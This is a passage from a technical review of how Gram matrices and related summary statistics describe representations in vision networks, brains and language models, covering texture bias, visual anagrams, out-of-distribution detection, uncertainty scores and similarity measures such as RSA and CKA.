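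For the transformers, the researchers averaged each layer's activations over all tokens and clipped extreme values, but they describe no such averaging for VGG-19. Synthesis scrambles the layout of a texture, which changes the activations at each position but may hardly affect their average. If VGG-19's activations kept their positions, the scrambling alone could explain its poor agreement across versions of a texture. Averaging them in the same way would be an easy way to test this.

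Comparing VGG-19's Gram matrices instead of its activations would give a very different answer for at least one pair. The Gatys textures match the photographs in those matrices, so by that measure each copy should lie very close to its original. The low agreement in VGG-19 is therefore a result about its activations and is little evidence about the Gram description. The Gatys textures, one of the three test sets, were also tailored to VGG-19, one of the four networks under comparison.

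Even a fair comparison could not have isolated the effect of architecture, because VGG-19 was both the only convolutional network of the four and the only one trained to classify labelled objects. De Paolis and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one convolutional network, and say this was because of computing costs. Based on the earlier clustering study, they expect other convolutional networks to behave like VGG-19.

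The researchers also suggest that their results reveal a possible limitation in how later models have applied Julesz's conjecture, and that such models may need to look beyond correlations between local features. Their experimental design gives little support for this. An average over tokens is a first-order statistic. If it predicts which textures people confuse, that fits Julesz's later view quite well, since he thought that only the first-order distribution of textons mattered at a glance. Attention changes the variables being averaged, because each token's activations can already depend on the whole image. To find out whether that matters for texture, the researchers would have to compare local and long-range features under the same summary.

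## Objects and their scrambled versions

Rearranging the details of an image changes how an object looks much more than how a texture looks. In 2022, the neuroscientists Akshay Jagadeesh and Justin Gardner tested whether this difference appears in the responses of object-selective areas of human visual cortex and of networks trained to recognise objects. People could easily tell real objects from scrambled versions, but models based on the brain areas and on the networks mostly could not. Texture statistics may therefore describe the responses of these brain areas and networks better than they describe what people see.

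### Finding the real object

Jagadeesh and Gardner scrambled photographs of objects by adapting an algorithm from Gatys and colleagues that matches the Gram matrices of VGG-19's channels. They matched the matrices separately within each region of the picture and varied the size of the regions. Smaller regions preserve more of the layout, as in Freeman and Simoncelli's model. When each quarter of the picture is one region, a dog's nose from the upper left stays somewhere in the upper left.

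The method can keep large, complicated features and scramble only their arrangement, because the deeper layers constrain those features. Shuffling small tiles of a photograph, by contrast, also breaks up every feature larger than a tile.

This makes earlier brain scans harder to interpret. Coggan, Allen and colleagues (2017), in *Differences in selectivity to natural images in early visual areas (V1–V3)*, note that high-level visual areas respond more to intact objects than to scrambled ones. But their scrambled images kept only the low-level properties of the photographs. With such images, a stronger response to the photograph could come from its arrangement, or just from complex features that the scrambling destroyed.

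In the main experiment, people saw a photograph among synthetic images with similar features and picked the odd one out. Jagadeesh and Gardner also scanned people's category-selective cortex, the areas that respond most to particular categories such as faces or places. They built "observer models" that did the same task from the recorded responses, choosing the image whose response pattern was least like the others. These models could not pick out the photograph. Observer models based on ImageNet-trained convolutional networks also failed, as did one based on a model of macaque IT.

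Noisy scans are unlikely to explain the failure in the brain data, because the same observer models could predict people's performance when the task was to tell categories apart. The responses therefore contained usable information about the images. Gram matrices likewise preserve an object's category better than its layout.

A network can fail this test and still respond differently to a photograph and its scrambled version. Its responses to two scrambled versions also differ, because each has the features in different places. The photograph stands out only if its response is further from those to the scrambled images than they are from each other. People see a dog and two jumbles, but these networks seem to represent the dog as another arrangement of the same parts.

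### How people could still see the object

People do the task with the same visual cortex, so some part of the brain must register the arrangement. Jagadeesh and Gardner found that category-selective cortex contains the necessary information. When they weighted its responses differently for each image, the weighted responses were more selective for the natural arrangement. They concluded that these areas supply complex, texture-like features, which later processing can combine to recognise whatever object a task requires.

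A made-up example shows how a change of weights can have this effect. Suppose that three units respond to details that vary from image to image, and a fourth responds weakly to the correct arrangement:

| Unit | Photograph | Scramble 1 | Scramble 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| D (arrangement) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The photograph is √204 (about 14.3) from each scramble, and the scrambles are √200 (about 14.1) from each other. A little noise would hide this difference. If a readout multiplies unit D by ten, the photograph is about 24.5 from each scramble, and the scrambles are still about 14.1 apart. The clustering test in the previous section had the same weakness.

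Choosing new weights for every image makes the test lenient, though, because a readout fitted to one photograph might pick up some accidental difference between that photograph and its scrambled versions. The test also doesn't explain how the brain would know which weights to use before it had recognised the object. Jagadeesh (2022), in the dissertation *Texture and object representation for human visual perception*, argues that attention is necessary to turn the texture-like responses into a form better suited to perceiving objects. Jagadeesh also argues that perception must be able to draw on different visual areas for different tasks, so it need not rely on category-selective cortex alone.

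Texture is also more useful to people than the odd-one-out task suggests. *Cortical representations supporting coarse and fine object categorization* reports that observers could distinguish some object categories using images that matched only the originals' network statistics. Other researchers have used "texforms", synthetic images that keep some texture and coarse form but look like blobs to most people. In EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, information about whether something is an animal and how large it is in real life appears as early for texforms as for the original photographs. Because texforms keep some coarse form, this result doesn't show what texture could do alone.

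### Predicting EEG from scrambled images

Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, tested whether a network must be given an intact image to predict the brain's response to that image. They recorded EEG from 57 people who passively watched a rapid stream of images, each shown for 100 milliseconds. The images were 200 photographs in three versions: the original, a texture made with the method of Gatys and colleagues, and the object cut out from its background.

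They measured how much the EEG responses to each pair of images differed, and did the same for five networks: AlexNet, VGG-16, two ResNets and a vision transformer. A table of these differences is closely related to the stimulus Gram matrix. They then fitted a weighted combination of each network's tables to the EEG table, and tested the predictions on 15 people and 100 images they had set aside.

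When people viewed the originals, a network's responses to the textures predicted the EEG almost as well as its responses to the originals did. The results section reports a marginal advantage for the originals, although the abstract calls the two "just as predictive". All five networks predicted the EEG best when people viewed the textures. Loke and colleagues conclude that networks predict EEG largely because networks and brains are both sensitive to texture.

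Brightness and colour may explain this result more simply. A texture made from a dark, reddish photograph is probably dark and reddish too, so responses to these properties alone would make the two versions similarly good predictors. Loke and colleagues describe their textures as "spatially confined" to the receptive field of VGG-19's first convolutional layer. If this means that they matched only that layer, the images preserved little more than colours and correlations between nearby pixels, and the experiment provides little evidence about the complex features that Jagadeesh and Gardner studied.

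The viewing conditions also matter. If attention turns texture-like responses into perceived objects, passive viewing at five images a second gives it little opportunity. The EEG might have depended more on arrangement if people had been looking for a particular object.

Other researchers are trying to explain why better object recognition doesn't reliably make a network better at predicting the brain. *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) attributes the match between networks and the visual system to texture, as its title indicates. *Scene segmentation processes drive EEG-DCNN alignment* instead proposes that EEG mostly reflects how the brain divides a scene into parts. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the good predictions from textures, which have no separate objects to divide, unless those predictions came from simple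 properties such as colour.

### Recordings from neurons

A voxel in a brain scan pools the activity of many neurons, and EEG pools even more. Either measurement could miss cells that respond more strongly to natural arrangements, so recordings from individual neurons are a valuable check.

*Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* describes recordings from IT in macaques that viewed unfamiliar objects whose shape, texture and pose varied independently. The neurons were reliably tuned to both shape and texture, but texture was easier to decode. The researchers also used the responses for a matching task, in which one option shared a sample's shape and the other shared its texture. Matches based on the neurons' responses consistently favoured texture, about as strongly as matches based on the networks' responses.

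This partly agrees with the human scans, since it suggests that IT supplies texture-like features and that later stages may do more to recognise shapes. But "texture" here means only surface pattern, which can change while an object's parts stay in place. Jagadeesh and Gardner instead kept the local features, including bits of outline, and moved them around. The neurons' preference for surface pattern therefore doesn't show that they ignore arrangement, and they did respond to shape.

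Evidence also suggests that neurons in later visual areas respond more strongly to object-like images. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* used each neuron's responses to guide a search for the images that it responded to most, with two image generators. DeePSim tended to produce texture-like images and BigGAN more object-like ones. The advantage gradually shifted towards BigGAN along the ventral pathway, which runs from early visual cortex to the areas that process objects.

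The search settings were the same throughout, so a difference in how easily the generators can be steered would not explain the shift. But the generators differ in architecture, training and how they represent features, and the experiment did not separate the effects of these differences. BigGAN's images could also be more effective because they contain more realistic parts, regardless of how those parts are arranged. Images that vary continuously between object and texture would be a better test. *Selectivity of neurons in macaque V4 for object and texture images* (Lieber, 2025) describes a set made for this purpose.

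### Texture bias and classification from patches

Researchers had already suspected that networks recognise objects mostly by texture. In an influential experiment published in 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested whether a classifier would answer "cat" or "elephant" when shown hybrid images, such as a cat's shape filled with elephant skin. People choose the shape about 95% of the time, while a standard ResNet-50 chooses the texture in 70% to 80% of trials, according to Doshi, Fel and colleagues in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*.

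In the same year, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge measured how accurately a classifier can label images without using their layout. Their networks, called BagNets, gather evidence for each category from small windows and average it over the image. This average is a first-order statistic of local features, much like Julesz's texton counts. BagNets with windows of 9, 17 and 33 pixels reach 41%, 55% and 61% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76% for a standard vision transformer. A network can therefore classify much of ImageNet without using the location of anything in the image, which helps explain why networks trained on it can neglect arrangement.

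Katherine Hermann, Ting Chen and Simon Kornblith replied in 2020 that the layers of these networks contain information about shape, but the output makes little use of it. Shape can therefore be decoded even from networks whose answers mostly follow texture. Jagadeesh and Gardner later reached a similar conclusion about visual cortex, except that people do use the information.

The hybrid images have a drawback, which is that they set shape against texture. A network can get a higher score for "shape bias" by becoming better at shape or by becoming worse at texture. Doshi and colleagues use a corrected version of the score,

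bias = √(S/(S + T)) × √(S/N),

where S and T are the numbers of answers that match the shape and the texture, and N is the number of trials. Suppose that a network gives 20 shape answers and 60 texture answers in 100 trials. Its score is about 0.22. If it loses 40 of its texture answers and gains no shape answers, the score rises to about 0.32.

Real networks show the same problem. Doshi and colleagues removed the background texture from the hybrid images without changing the object, and scores rose substantially across 86 networks. The gain was about as large as that from training a network on images whose textures are unrelated to the objects, a popular way to increase shape bias.

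### Visual anagrams

Doshi and colleagues wanted a test that a network could not pass merely by ignoring texture. They made pairs of images from the same 16 square pieces, arranged one way to show a wolf, for example, and another way to show an elephant. A diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture by removing noise in small steps, can produce such a pair:

1. Start with noise and choose a random rearrangement of the 16 pieces.
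2. Estimate the noise to remove if the picture is to become a wolf.
3. Rearrange the pieces and estimate the noise to remove if the picture is to become an elephant.
4. Put the second estimate back in the original order, combine it with the first and remove that noise.
5. Repeat until the picture is clear in both arrangements.

The 72 pairs covered nine kinds of animal. A network's Configural Shape Score is the percentage of pairs in which it identifies both animals correctly. Guessing would give 1/81, or about 1.2%.

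A statistic that measures each piece and ignores its position does even worse than guessing. Rearranging the pieces leaves the total unchanged, as with the striped and halved patterns in the first section, so a classifier that receives only this total must give both images the same answer. Since the images show different animals, at least one answer is wrong, and the score is exactly 0.

The channel Gram matrix of a real layer can differ somewhat between an image and its scrambled version, because the layer's filters also cover the seams between pieces. Each piece is 64 pixels wide. About 94% of 3-pixel windows lie inside a single piece, but only 25% of 33-pixel windows do, and windows wider than 64 pixels always cross a seam. The Gram matrices of deep layers can therefore differ between the two images, even though those of the first layer must be nearly the same. Cropping the images from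 256 to 224 pixels adds another small difference, because it trims different pieces in each arrangement.

BagNets limited to windows of 9, 17 and 33 pixels solved only 2, 1 and 4 of the 72 pairs, respectively. Doshi and colleagues take this as evidence that no network can pass by using the seams. The evidence is convincing for small windows, but it can't show whether features 50 or 100 pixels wide would be enough.

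Other networks did far better:

| Network | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | Labelled photographs | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled photographs | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Photographs without labels | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Photographs with captions | 75.0% | 77.8% |

ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. The highest scores came from transformers trained without labels or with captions, and the best approached the score of people who saw each picture for 750 milliseconds. Jagadeesh and Gardner's result for networks is therefore best read as applying to ImageNet-trained convolutional networks, although their task was different. ViT-B/16 solved only five more pairs than ResNet-50, so being a transformer is not enough for a high score, which is also relevant to the transformer comparison in the previous section.

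Training on unrelated textures, training against adversarial changes to the image, and silencing all but the most active units each made networks favour shape in the hybrid images, but produced little or no improvement on the anagrams.

A low score could mean only that a network has trouble with the style of the pictures, which all look like black paint on a grey background. A network that got each image right half the time, independently, would solve about 25% of the pairs. Doshi and colleagues reply that even low-scoring networks can recognise single images from the set. They also made 1,440 new pairs, and the 86 networks' scores on these correlated at 0.99 with their original scores. This shows that the measurement is stable, but any problem with the style would affect the new pairs too.

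Comparing activations is more informative because it shows whether a network groups images by their pieces or by the animal they depict. At every layer of ResNet-50, activations were more similar for two images made from the same pieces than for two images of the same animal. EVA-CLIP G/14, a caption-trained transformer that scored 77.8%, showed the same pattern in its early layers. Just past its midpoint, activations for images of the same animal started to become more similar, and by the last layers, sharing pieces no longer affected how similar two images' activations were.

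Networks with higher scores also handled noisy images better (a correlation of 0.81) and relied less on backgrounds (0.76). Shape bias correlated less strongly with both (0.62 and 0.32). Losing information about arrangement therefore seems to affect more than performance on puzzles, although strong networks tend to do well on many tests.

### How transformers use the arrangement

In a vision transformer, tokens can exchange information only through attention. Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in one layer of DINOv2-B/14 at a time. The score fell sharply when each token could attend only to others within one or two steps, especially if the restricted layer was in the middle of the network, but it hardly changed when tokens could attend only to others further away. The low-scoring ViT-B/16 depended less on distant tokens.

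DINOv2's tokens are 14 pixels wide, so two steps cover 28 pixels, less than half the width of a puzzle piece. Some of the blocked connections therefore linked tokens within the same piece. The experiment shows that the network needs attention over longer distances, but it doesn't isolate the connections between pieces.

Attention alone would not be enough, because it treats the tokens as an unordered set. The seams of the anagrams fall exactly on the borders between ViT-B/16's 16-pixel tokens. Without some code for position, the network would receive the same set of tokens for both images, apart from the trimmed edges, and would have almost no basis for telling them apart. The type of code makes a large difference:

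| Position code in ViT-B/16 | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|
| Absolute (a learned code for each position) | 23.6% |
| Relative | 38.9% |
| Rotary | 51.4% |
| Mixed rotary | 48.6% |
| Mixed rotary and absolute | 52.8% |

Relative and rotary position codes make attention between two tokens depend on the distance and direction between them. Berger and Memisevic added the same kind of information to the Gram matrix with shifted copies.

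Doshi and colleagues nevertheless think that high scores come mainly from the training objective. DINOv2 trains a "student" network, given a small crop of a photograph, to match the output of a "teacher" network given a larger view, which rewards working out the whole from a part. Training on captions may have a similar effect, because captions describe the whole picture. Learning to fill in missing pixels was not enough by itself to produce high scores.

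The explanation is plausible, but the results with position codes weaken it. A ViT-B/16 trained on labelled photographs scored over 50% with a rotary position code, not far below DINOv2-B/14. The networks in the survey also learned from different collections of images, some far larger than ImageNet. Separating these causes would require training one architecture on the same photographs with each objective.

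## Flagging unfamiliar inputs and unreliable answers

An image classifier must assign every picture to one of the classes it learned, even when the picture shows something else. A network trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles will label a photograph of a house number as one of those ten, often with high confidence. To catch such errors, researchers look for signs of unfamiliar input in the network's activations, a task they call out-of-distribution detection.

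To flag unfamiliar inputs, a summary statistic needs to preserve much less information than in the earlier cases. It can lose the image's appearance and the arrangement of its parts, as long as its values differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

### Gram matrices outside their usual range

Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, compare an image's channel Gram matrices with those of training images that received the same label:

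1. At each layer, raise every activation to a power p, compute the Gram matrix, and take the pth root of each entry. Do this for every p from 1 to 10.
2. For each class, record the smallest and largest value of every entry over the training images that the network assigned to that class.
3. Run the new image through the network and compare its entries with the ranges for the predicted class. An entry inside its range scores 0. An entry outside scores its distance from the nearest limit, divided by that limit.
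4. Add up the scores in each layer, divide by the layer's average total on familiar images set aside for this purpose, and add the layers together.
5. Flag the image if the result exceeds a threshold that 95% of familiar images stay below.

Suppose an entry ranges from 10 to 20 for training images labelled "dog". A new image with that label and a value of 26 scores (26 − 20)/20 = 0.3 on that entry, while one with a value of 15 scores 0. The method needs no examples of unfamiliar images.

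The entries of the matrix for power p are

G_ij(p) = (Σ_k F_ik^p F_jk^p)^(1/p).

Each term multiplies 2p activations, so the statistic has order 2 at p = 1 and order 20 at p = 10, but it never combines more than two channels. As p grows, the strongest joint response increasingly determines the entry. The patterns (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) from the first section both give 4 at p = 1, but at p = 10 the first still gives 4 and the second gives about 1.15. Higher powers can therefore distinguish some patterns that look identical in the ordinary matrix because it mixes means with variances.

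Sastry and Oore added the powers because many tiny activations from an unfamiliar image could produce normal-looking entries. When they tested one power at a time, higher powers improved detection in 24 of 28 combinations of network, training images and unfamiliar images.

The relations between channels mattered much less. Across 24 of these combinations, the diagonal entries alone caught 95.4% of unfamiliar images on average, and the full matrices caught 95.7%. (The full-matrix version used row sums, which made almost no difference.) The off-diagonal entries helped more when Sastry and Oore scored each entry by its distance from the class average instead of the class range, but that method caught fewer images overall. The relations also mattered more in texture synthesis, where Berger and Memisevic found that matching only the diagonal made parts of different objects blend together.

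### Distance from the class averages

The main competitor was a method from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They average each channel over all positions, which leaves a list f of channel means for each image. From the training images, they compute the average list μ_c for each class c and a single covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, for the deviations from those averages. The score of a new image is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class:

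d² = min_c (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c).

The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations that are rare in familiar images. Suppose two channels each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. If an image puts both channels 1 above average, d² is about 1.05, because the channels usually rise together. If it puts one channel 1 above average and the other 1 below, d² is 20.

Both methods use second-order statistics, but the Gram matrix averages over positions within one image, while the Mahalanobis covariance averages over images in the training set. Each image contributes only its channel means, which are first-order statistics, to that covariance.

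Lee and colleagues also adjusted each image slightly to reduce its distance, and combined the distances from several layers. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, these additions raised the detection rate for house-number photographs from 54.5% to 96.4%. However, they fitted the weights for combining layers using examples of the unfamiliar images the method was meant to detect. When they tuned it on deliberately distorted familiar images instead, the detection rate for house numbers fell from 91.9% to 41.9% in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. In many other combinations of network and dataset, the rate hardly changed.

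Sastry and Oore compared the two methods with a simple baseline, the probability that the network assigns to its chosen class. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images that each method caught with a ResNet. Flagging images at random would catch 5%.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Baseline | Mahalanobis | Gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes, shrunk | 49.8 | 98.8 | 99.6 |
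| CIFAR-10 | Scenes, cropped | 48.6 | 81.3 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 50.5 | 87.8 | 97.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 33.3 | 41.6 | 32.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes, shrunk | 18.8 | 90.9 | 96.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes, cropped | 18.7 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 20.3 | 91.9 | 80.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 19.1 | 20.2 | 12.2 |

The Gram method usually did best on images very different from the training set, even though only the Mahalanobis method was tuned on unfamiliar examples. Its lead on house-number images when CIFAR-10 was the training set is doubtful, because the table lists 87.8% for the Mahalanobis method, while Lee and colleagues had reported 96.4%.

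The Gram method did no better than the baseline on images close to the training classes, and using the higher powers made it worse at telling CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10. This is a serious weakness because a classifier in use will often receive images of objects that resemble its training classes.

Both methods also caught far fewer scenes when the images were cropped than when they were shrunk. Shrinking a large photograph to 32 by 32 pixels changes its fine detail, and Sastry and Oore found that early layers were the most useful for detection. The detectors may therefore have responded partly to the effects of shrinking. But cropping changes the visible content, which could also explain the difference.

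### Results on later benchmarks

Newer benchmarks separate "near" from "far" unfamiliar images. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared nearly 40 methods and their combinations on ImageNet and found that none was always best. Most benchmarks report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one; guessing scores 50%. On an earlier version of the same benchmark, *Hybrid Energy Based Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) reports an AUROC of 89.2% for the Gram method on far images but only 68.3% on near ones.

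A corrected version of the Mahalanobis distance has performed better. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) rescales every activation vector to length 1 before computing the means and covariance. Across many ImageNet networks, this was the best method on average, while the uncorrected distance had given very uneven results.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs remains difficult even under controlled conditions. In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 22 methods on photographs of single items, such as grains or nuts, taken by an industrial sorting machine against a plain blue background. They conclude that reliable detection is unsolved, even for images that look nothing like the training set.

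A detector with a high score can also be sensitive to changes it should ignore. Zhang and colleagues point out that a blurry dog is still a dog, so a good detector should accept familiar classes under changed conditions, but this was difficult for all the methods they tested. On the medical images in *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a multi-layer Mahalanobis method reached an AUROC of 91.8% for near unfamiliar images, compared with 63.2% for the single-layer version. But the multi-layer method reached 99.2% when separating ordinary images from images of familiar categories under changed conditions, so it detected changed conditions more reliably than new content.

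### The spread of a response's hidden states

Language models have a similar problem, since they can give wrong answers in fluent, confident prose. In *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs*, Medina, Isufaj and colleagues (2026) look for signs of such errors in the model's hidden states, which are its activations for each token at each layer.

For a response of T tokens, they put one hidden state in each row of a table H and compute K = HHᵀ. This resembles the stimulus Gram matrix, with the tokens of one response in place of separate inputs. They then calculate an entropy, which is the logarithm of

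D = (tr K)² / Σ_ij K_ij²,

where tr K is the sum of the diagonal. D is an effective number of directions. If three tokens have identical hidden states, D is 1. If the three states have equal length and are at right angles, D is 3. Medina and colleagues adjust the entropy for the response's length and average it over layers. They expect the states to stay close to a few directions when the model retrieves a fact it has learned well, and to spread out when it doesn't have the fact.

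The paper describes the hidden states as a trajectory that drifts, but D contains no information about the order of the tokens, because reordering them only rearranges the rows and columns of K. The units-by-units table HᵀH, the counterpart of the channel Gram matrix, gives exactly the same D.

Their final score, GLU, multiplies a measure of uncertainty about individual tokens by 1 + S, where S is the adjusted entropy, between 0 and 1. They tested GLU on three models and six sets of questions, and report that it has the highest AUROC in 13 of the 18 combinations, counting ties, but that comparison includes only two of their four baselines. Against all four, GLU is best or tied in nine. Its mean AUROC is 0.676, slightly above the 0.655 for averaging the log-probabilities of the response's tokens.

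It is unclear how much of this comes from the Gram matrix, because none of the reported comparisons scores the entropy alone. The closest test multiplies the kind of token score used by one baseline, LogTokU, by 1 + S, and its mean AUROC is 0.574, the same as LogTokU's. The entropy was meant to catch confident wrong answers, but the factor 1 + S can at most double a score, so an answer with almost no token uncertainty still scores very low however widely its hidden states spread. Medina and colleagues do show that one model's wrong answers to trivia questions tended to have higher entropy, so the entropy probably contains some useful information.

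INSIDE, a method from 2024, samples several answers to the same question, takes one hidden-state vector from each, and computes a score from the covariance of these vectors. The score rises when the answers differ in meaning, whereas the entropy of Medina and colleagues measures variation within a single answer.

### One average per sentence

Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *In Machina N400*, tested whether higher moments improve on a mean. They gave 1,520 short sentences to Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model. Half ended sensibly ("The baker near the school bakes bread") and half absurdly ("bakes sunlight").

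At each of 32 layers, they pooled each sentence's activations across all tokens and units and computed five numbers: the mean, median, variance, skewness and kurtosis. They then trained linear classifiers to identify the absurd sentences. No combination of the five did reliably better than the mean alone. Accuracy was above chance from layer 18 to layer 30, with a peak AUROC of 0.723 at layer 22.

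It is surprising that one average over all units works at all. But the experiment provides little evidence about higher-order statistics in general, because its five numbers describe only the pooled distribution of activations. They don't record which units were active or how units varied together, so the study didn't test whether covariances between units would help.

For the same reason, the results don't show that the early layers lack information about the absurd ending. Suppose an absurd word raises one unit by 3 and lowers another by 3. The mean doesn't change, but a linear readout with a separate weight for each unit could easily detect the difference. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou interpret the late rise in accuracy as a parallel to human reading, in which the brain responds to a word's meaning after first analyzing the sentence's structure. A readout from the individual units would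 better test when the information appears.

The results at the successful layers also have another possible explanation. Words such as "sunlight" and "gravity" may differ from "bread" and "murals" in frequency or abstractness, and the mean could reflect those differences. Using every noun in both sensible and absurd sentences would help rule this out.

### Detecting a change without describing it

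An alarm reduces an input to one number and compares it with a threshold. Many unrelated changes can push that number over the threshold. A Gram score might be high because a picture contains an unknown animal, shows a house number, or has been resized, and these cases can't be distinguished from the score alone. Likewise, the mean activation in Phi-2 can differ between two groups of sentences, but we can't tell from the mean which word caused the difference.

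To test whether a statistic describes content, researchers would need to predict something more specific from it, such as which unfamiliar object appears in the image. They would also need to intervene, for example by changing the statistic to remove a concept, to find out whether the network uses that information.

A detector's failure to flag unfamiliar inputs is also only weak evidence that the summary statistics lack the necessary information. Sastry and Oore's detector could barely separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, but it does not learn which Gram matrix entries distinguish one object from another. Clustering Gram matrices by unweighted distances has the same limitation.

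## Comparing two networks by the similarities among their responses

A channel Gram matrix is useful for comparing two images in one network but not for comparing two networks, because channel 12 in one network doesn't correspond to channel 12 in the other. Even networks with the same design learn different units if they start from different random weights. A stimulus Gram matrix avoids this problem because its rows and columns stand for inputs. Any two networks that process the same images produce matrices of the same size, however many units they have.

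### From responses to a score

Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced representational similarity analysis (RSA) in 2008 to let neuroscientists compare brains with one another and with computer models. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Present the same inputs to both systems and record the responses.
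2. Within each system, measure the distance between the responses to every pair of inputs.
3. Correlate the two sets of distances.

Loke and colleagues compared EEG recordings with networks in much this way. The researcher chooses the type of distance and the type of correlation.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses products instead of distances. Kornblith and colleagues proposed it for neural networks in 2019, and a survey, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), lists it among the most widely used measures. Let X and Y be the two networks' responses, with a row for each input, after subtracting each unit's mean. With K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ,

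CKA = Σ_ab K_ab L_ab / (‖K‖ ‖L‖) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables when each is written out as one long list, and it runs from 0 to 1.

Three inputs are enough for an example. Network A has two units and network B has one:

| Input | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 1) | 1 |
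| Dog | (1, −1) | 1 |
| Car | (−2, 0) | −2 |

The rows of K are (2, 0, −2), (0, 2, −2) and (−2, −2, 4), and those of L are (1, 1, −2), (1, 1, −2) and (−2, −2, 4). Multiplying K and L entry by entry and adding the products gives 36. The squared entries add up to 40 for K and 36 for L, so CKA is 36/(√40 × √36), or about 0.95.

RSA gives an even higher score. The distances for cat–dog, cat–car and dog–car are 2, 3.16 and 3.16 in network A and 0, 3 and 3 in network B. The correlation between these two lists is exactly 1.

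Yet network B responds identically to the cat and the dog, so no later layer could distinguish them. Network A's second unit does separate them, but it varies less than the first, with a sum of squares of 2 compared with 6. Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA compares every principal component of one network with every principal component of the other and weights each comparison by the product of the two components' variances. A network with only A's cat–dog unit would therefore have a CKA of 0.32 with A.

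### Why rotations should not matter

Rotating a network's units doesn't change its stimulus Gram matrix, as in the first section, so it doesn't change CKA. This makes CKA suitable for comparing networks that have no units in common. Multiplying all of a network's responses by one constant doesn't change CKA either.

It is harder to decide whether a measure should ignore transformations that stretch some directions more than others. The next layer can undo any invertible linear transformation, including these, by changing its weights. For this reason, Maithra Raghu and colleagues proposed a measure based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the weighted sums of each network's units that correlate best with each other. Stretching either set of responses doesn't change the CCA result.

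Kornblith and colleagues had two objections to similarity measures that ignore all invertible linear transformations. They proved that such a measure must give the same score to every layer that has at least as many units as there are inputs, if the layer's responses to those inputs are linearly independent. With 100 images and 512 units, for example, some linear map turns almost any set of responses into any other. They also argued that how much the responses vary along each direction is informative, because networks trained from different starting weights develop similar large principal components.

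Both arguments are good, but following the second means using variance as a sign of importance in CKA, and most of the failures below come from this choice.

### Matching layers across training runs

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten convolutional networks with the same design but different starting weights. For each layer of one network, they used each measure to find the most similar layer of another, which should be the layer at the same depth. The match was correct 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, and between 1.4% and 15.1% with five measures based on CCA. Guessing would be correct about 10% of the time.

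A measure scores well on this test by finding what training runs have in common, so the test favours measures that emphasise large components. The results were also less decisive on transformers, where all the measures did reasonably well and one version of CCA slightly outperformed linear CKA.

A second result is better evidence that CKA relates to what a network does. In a network eight times as deep as the original, CKA indicated that more than half of the layers were nearly the same as the last one. Kornblith and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on each layer and found that accuracy stopped improving before the halfway point, which confirmed that the extra layers were doing little.

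### Agreement between linear readouts

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) gives the best theoretical reason to care about CKA. It shows that CKA measures how closely, on average, linear readouts from the two networks agree across many possible tasks.

Take M inputs and a target z, which assigns each input a number, such as 1 for animals and −1 for vehicles. Write a linear readout of X as Xw, and choose the weights w that maximise

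(1/M) zᵀXw − (b/2)‖w‖²,

which rewards agreement with the target and penalises large weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = Xᵀz/(Mb), so the readout is XXᵀz/(Mb), or Kz apart from a constant. The other network's readout is likewise Lz. The agreement between them is their dot product, zᵀKLz. If the target values for different inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the average of this over targets is the trace of KL, the numerator of CKA. Dividing by each network's agreement with itself, in the same way, gives CKA.

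In the example, the target that separates cat from dog is (1, −1, 0). Network A's readout for it is (2, −2, 0) and network B's is (0, 0, 0), so the readouts don't agree at all. For the target that separates animals from cars, (1, 1, −2), both networks give (6, 6, −12). CKA averages over such tasks and is high because both networks produce large readouts on the second task.

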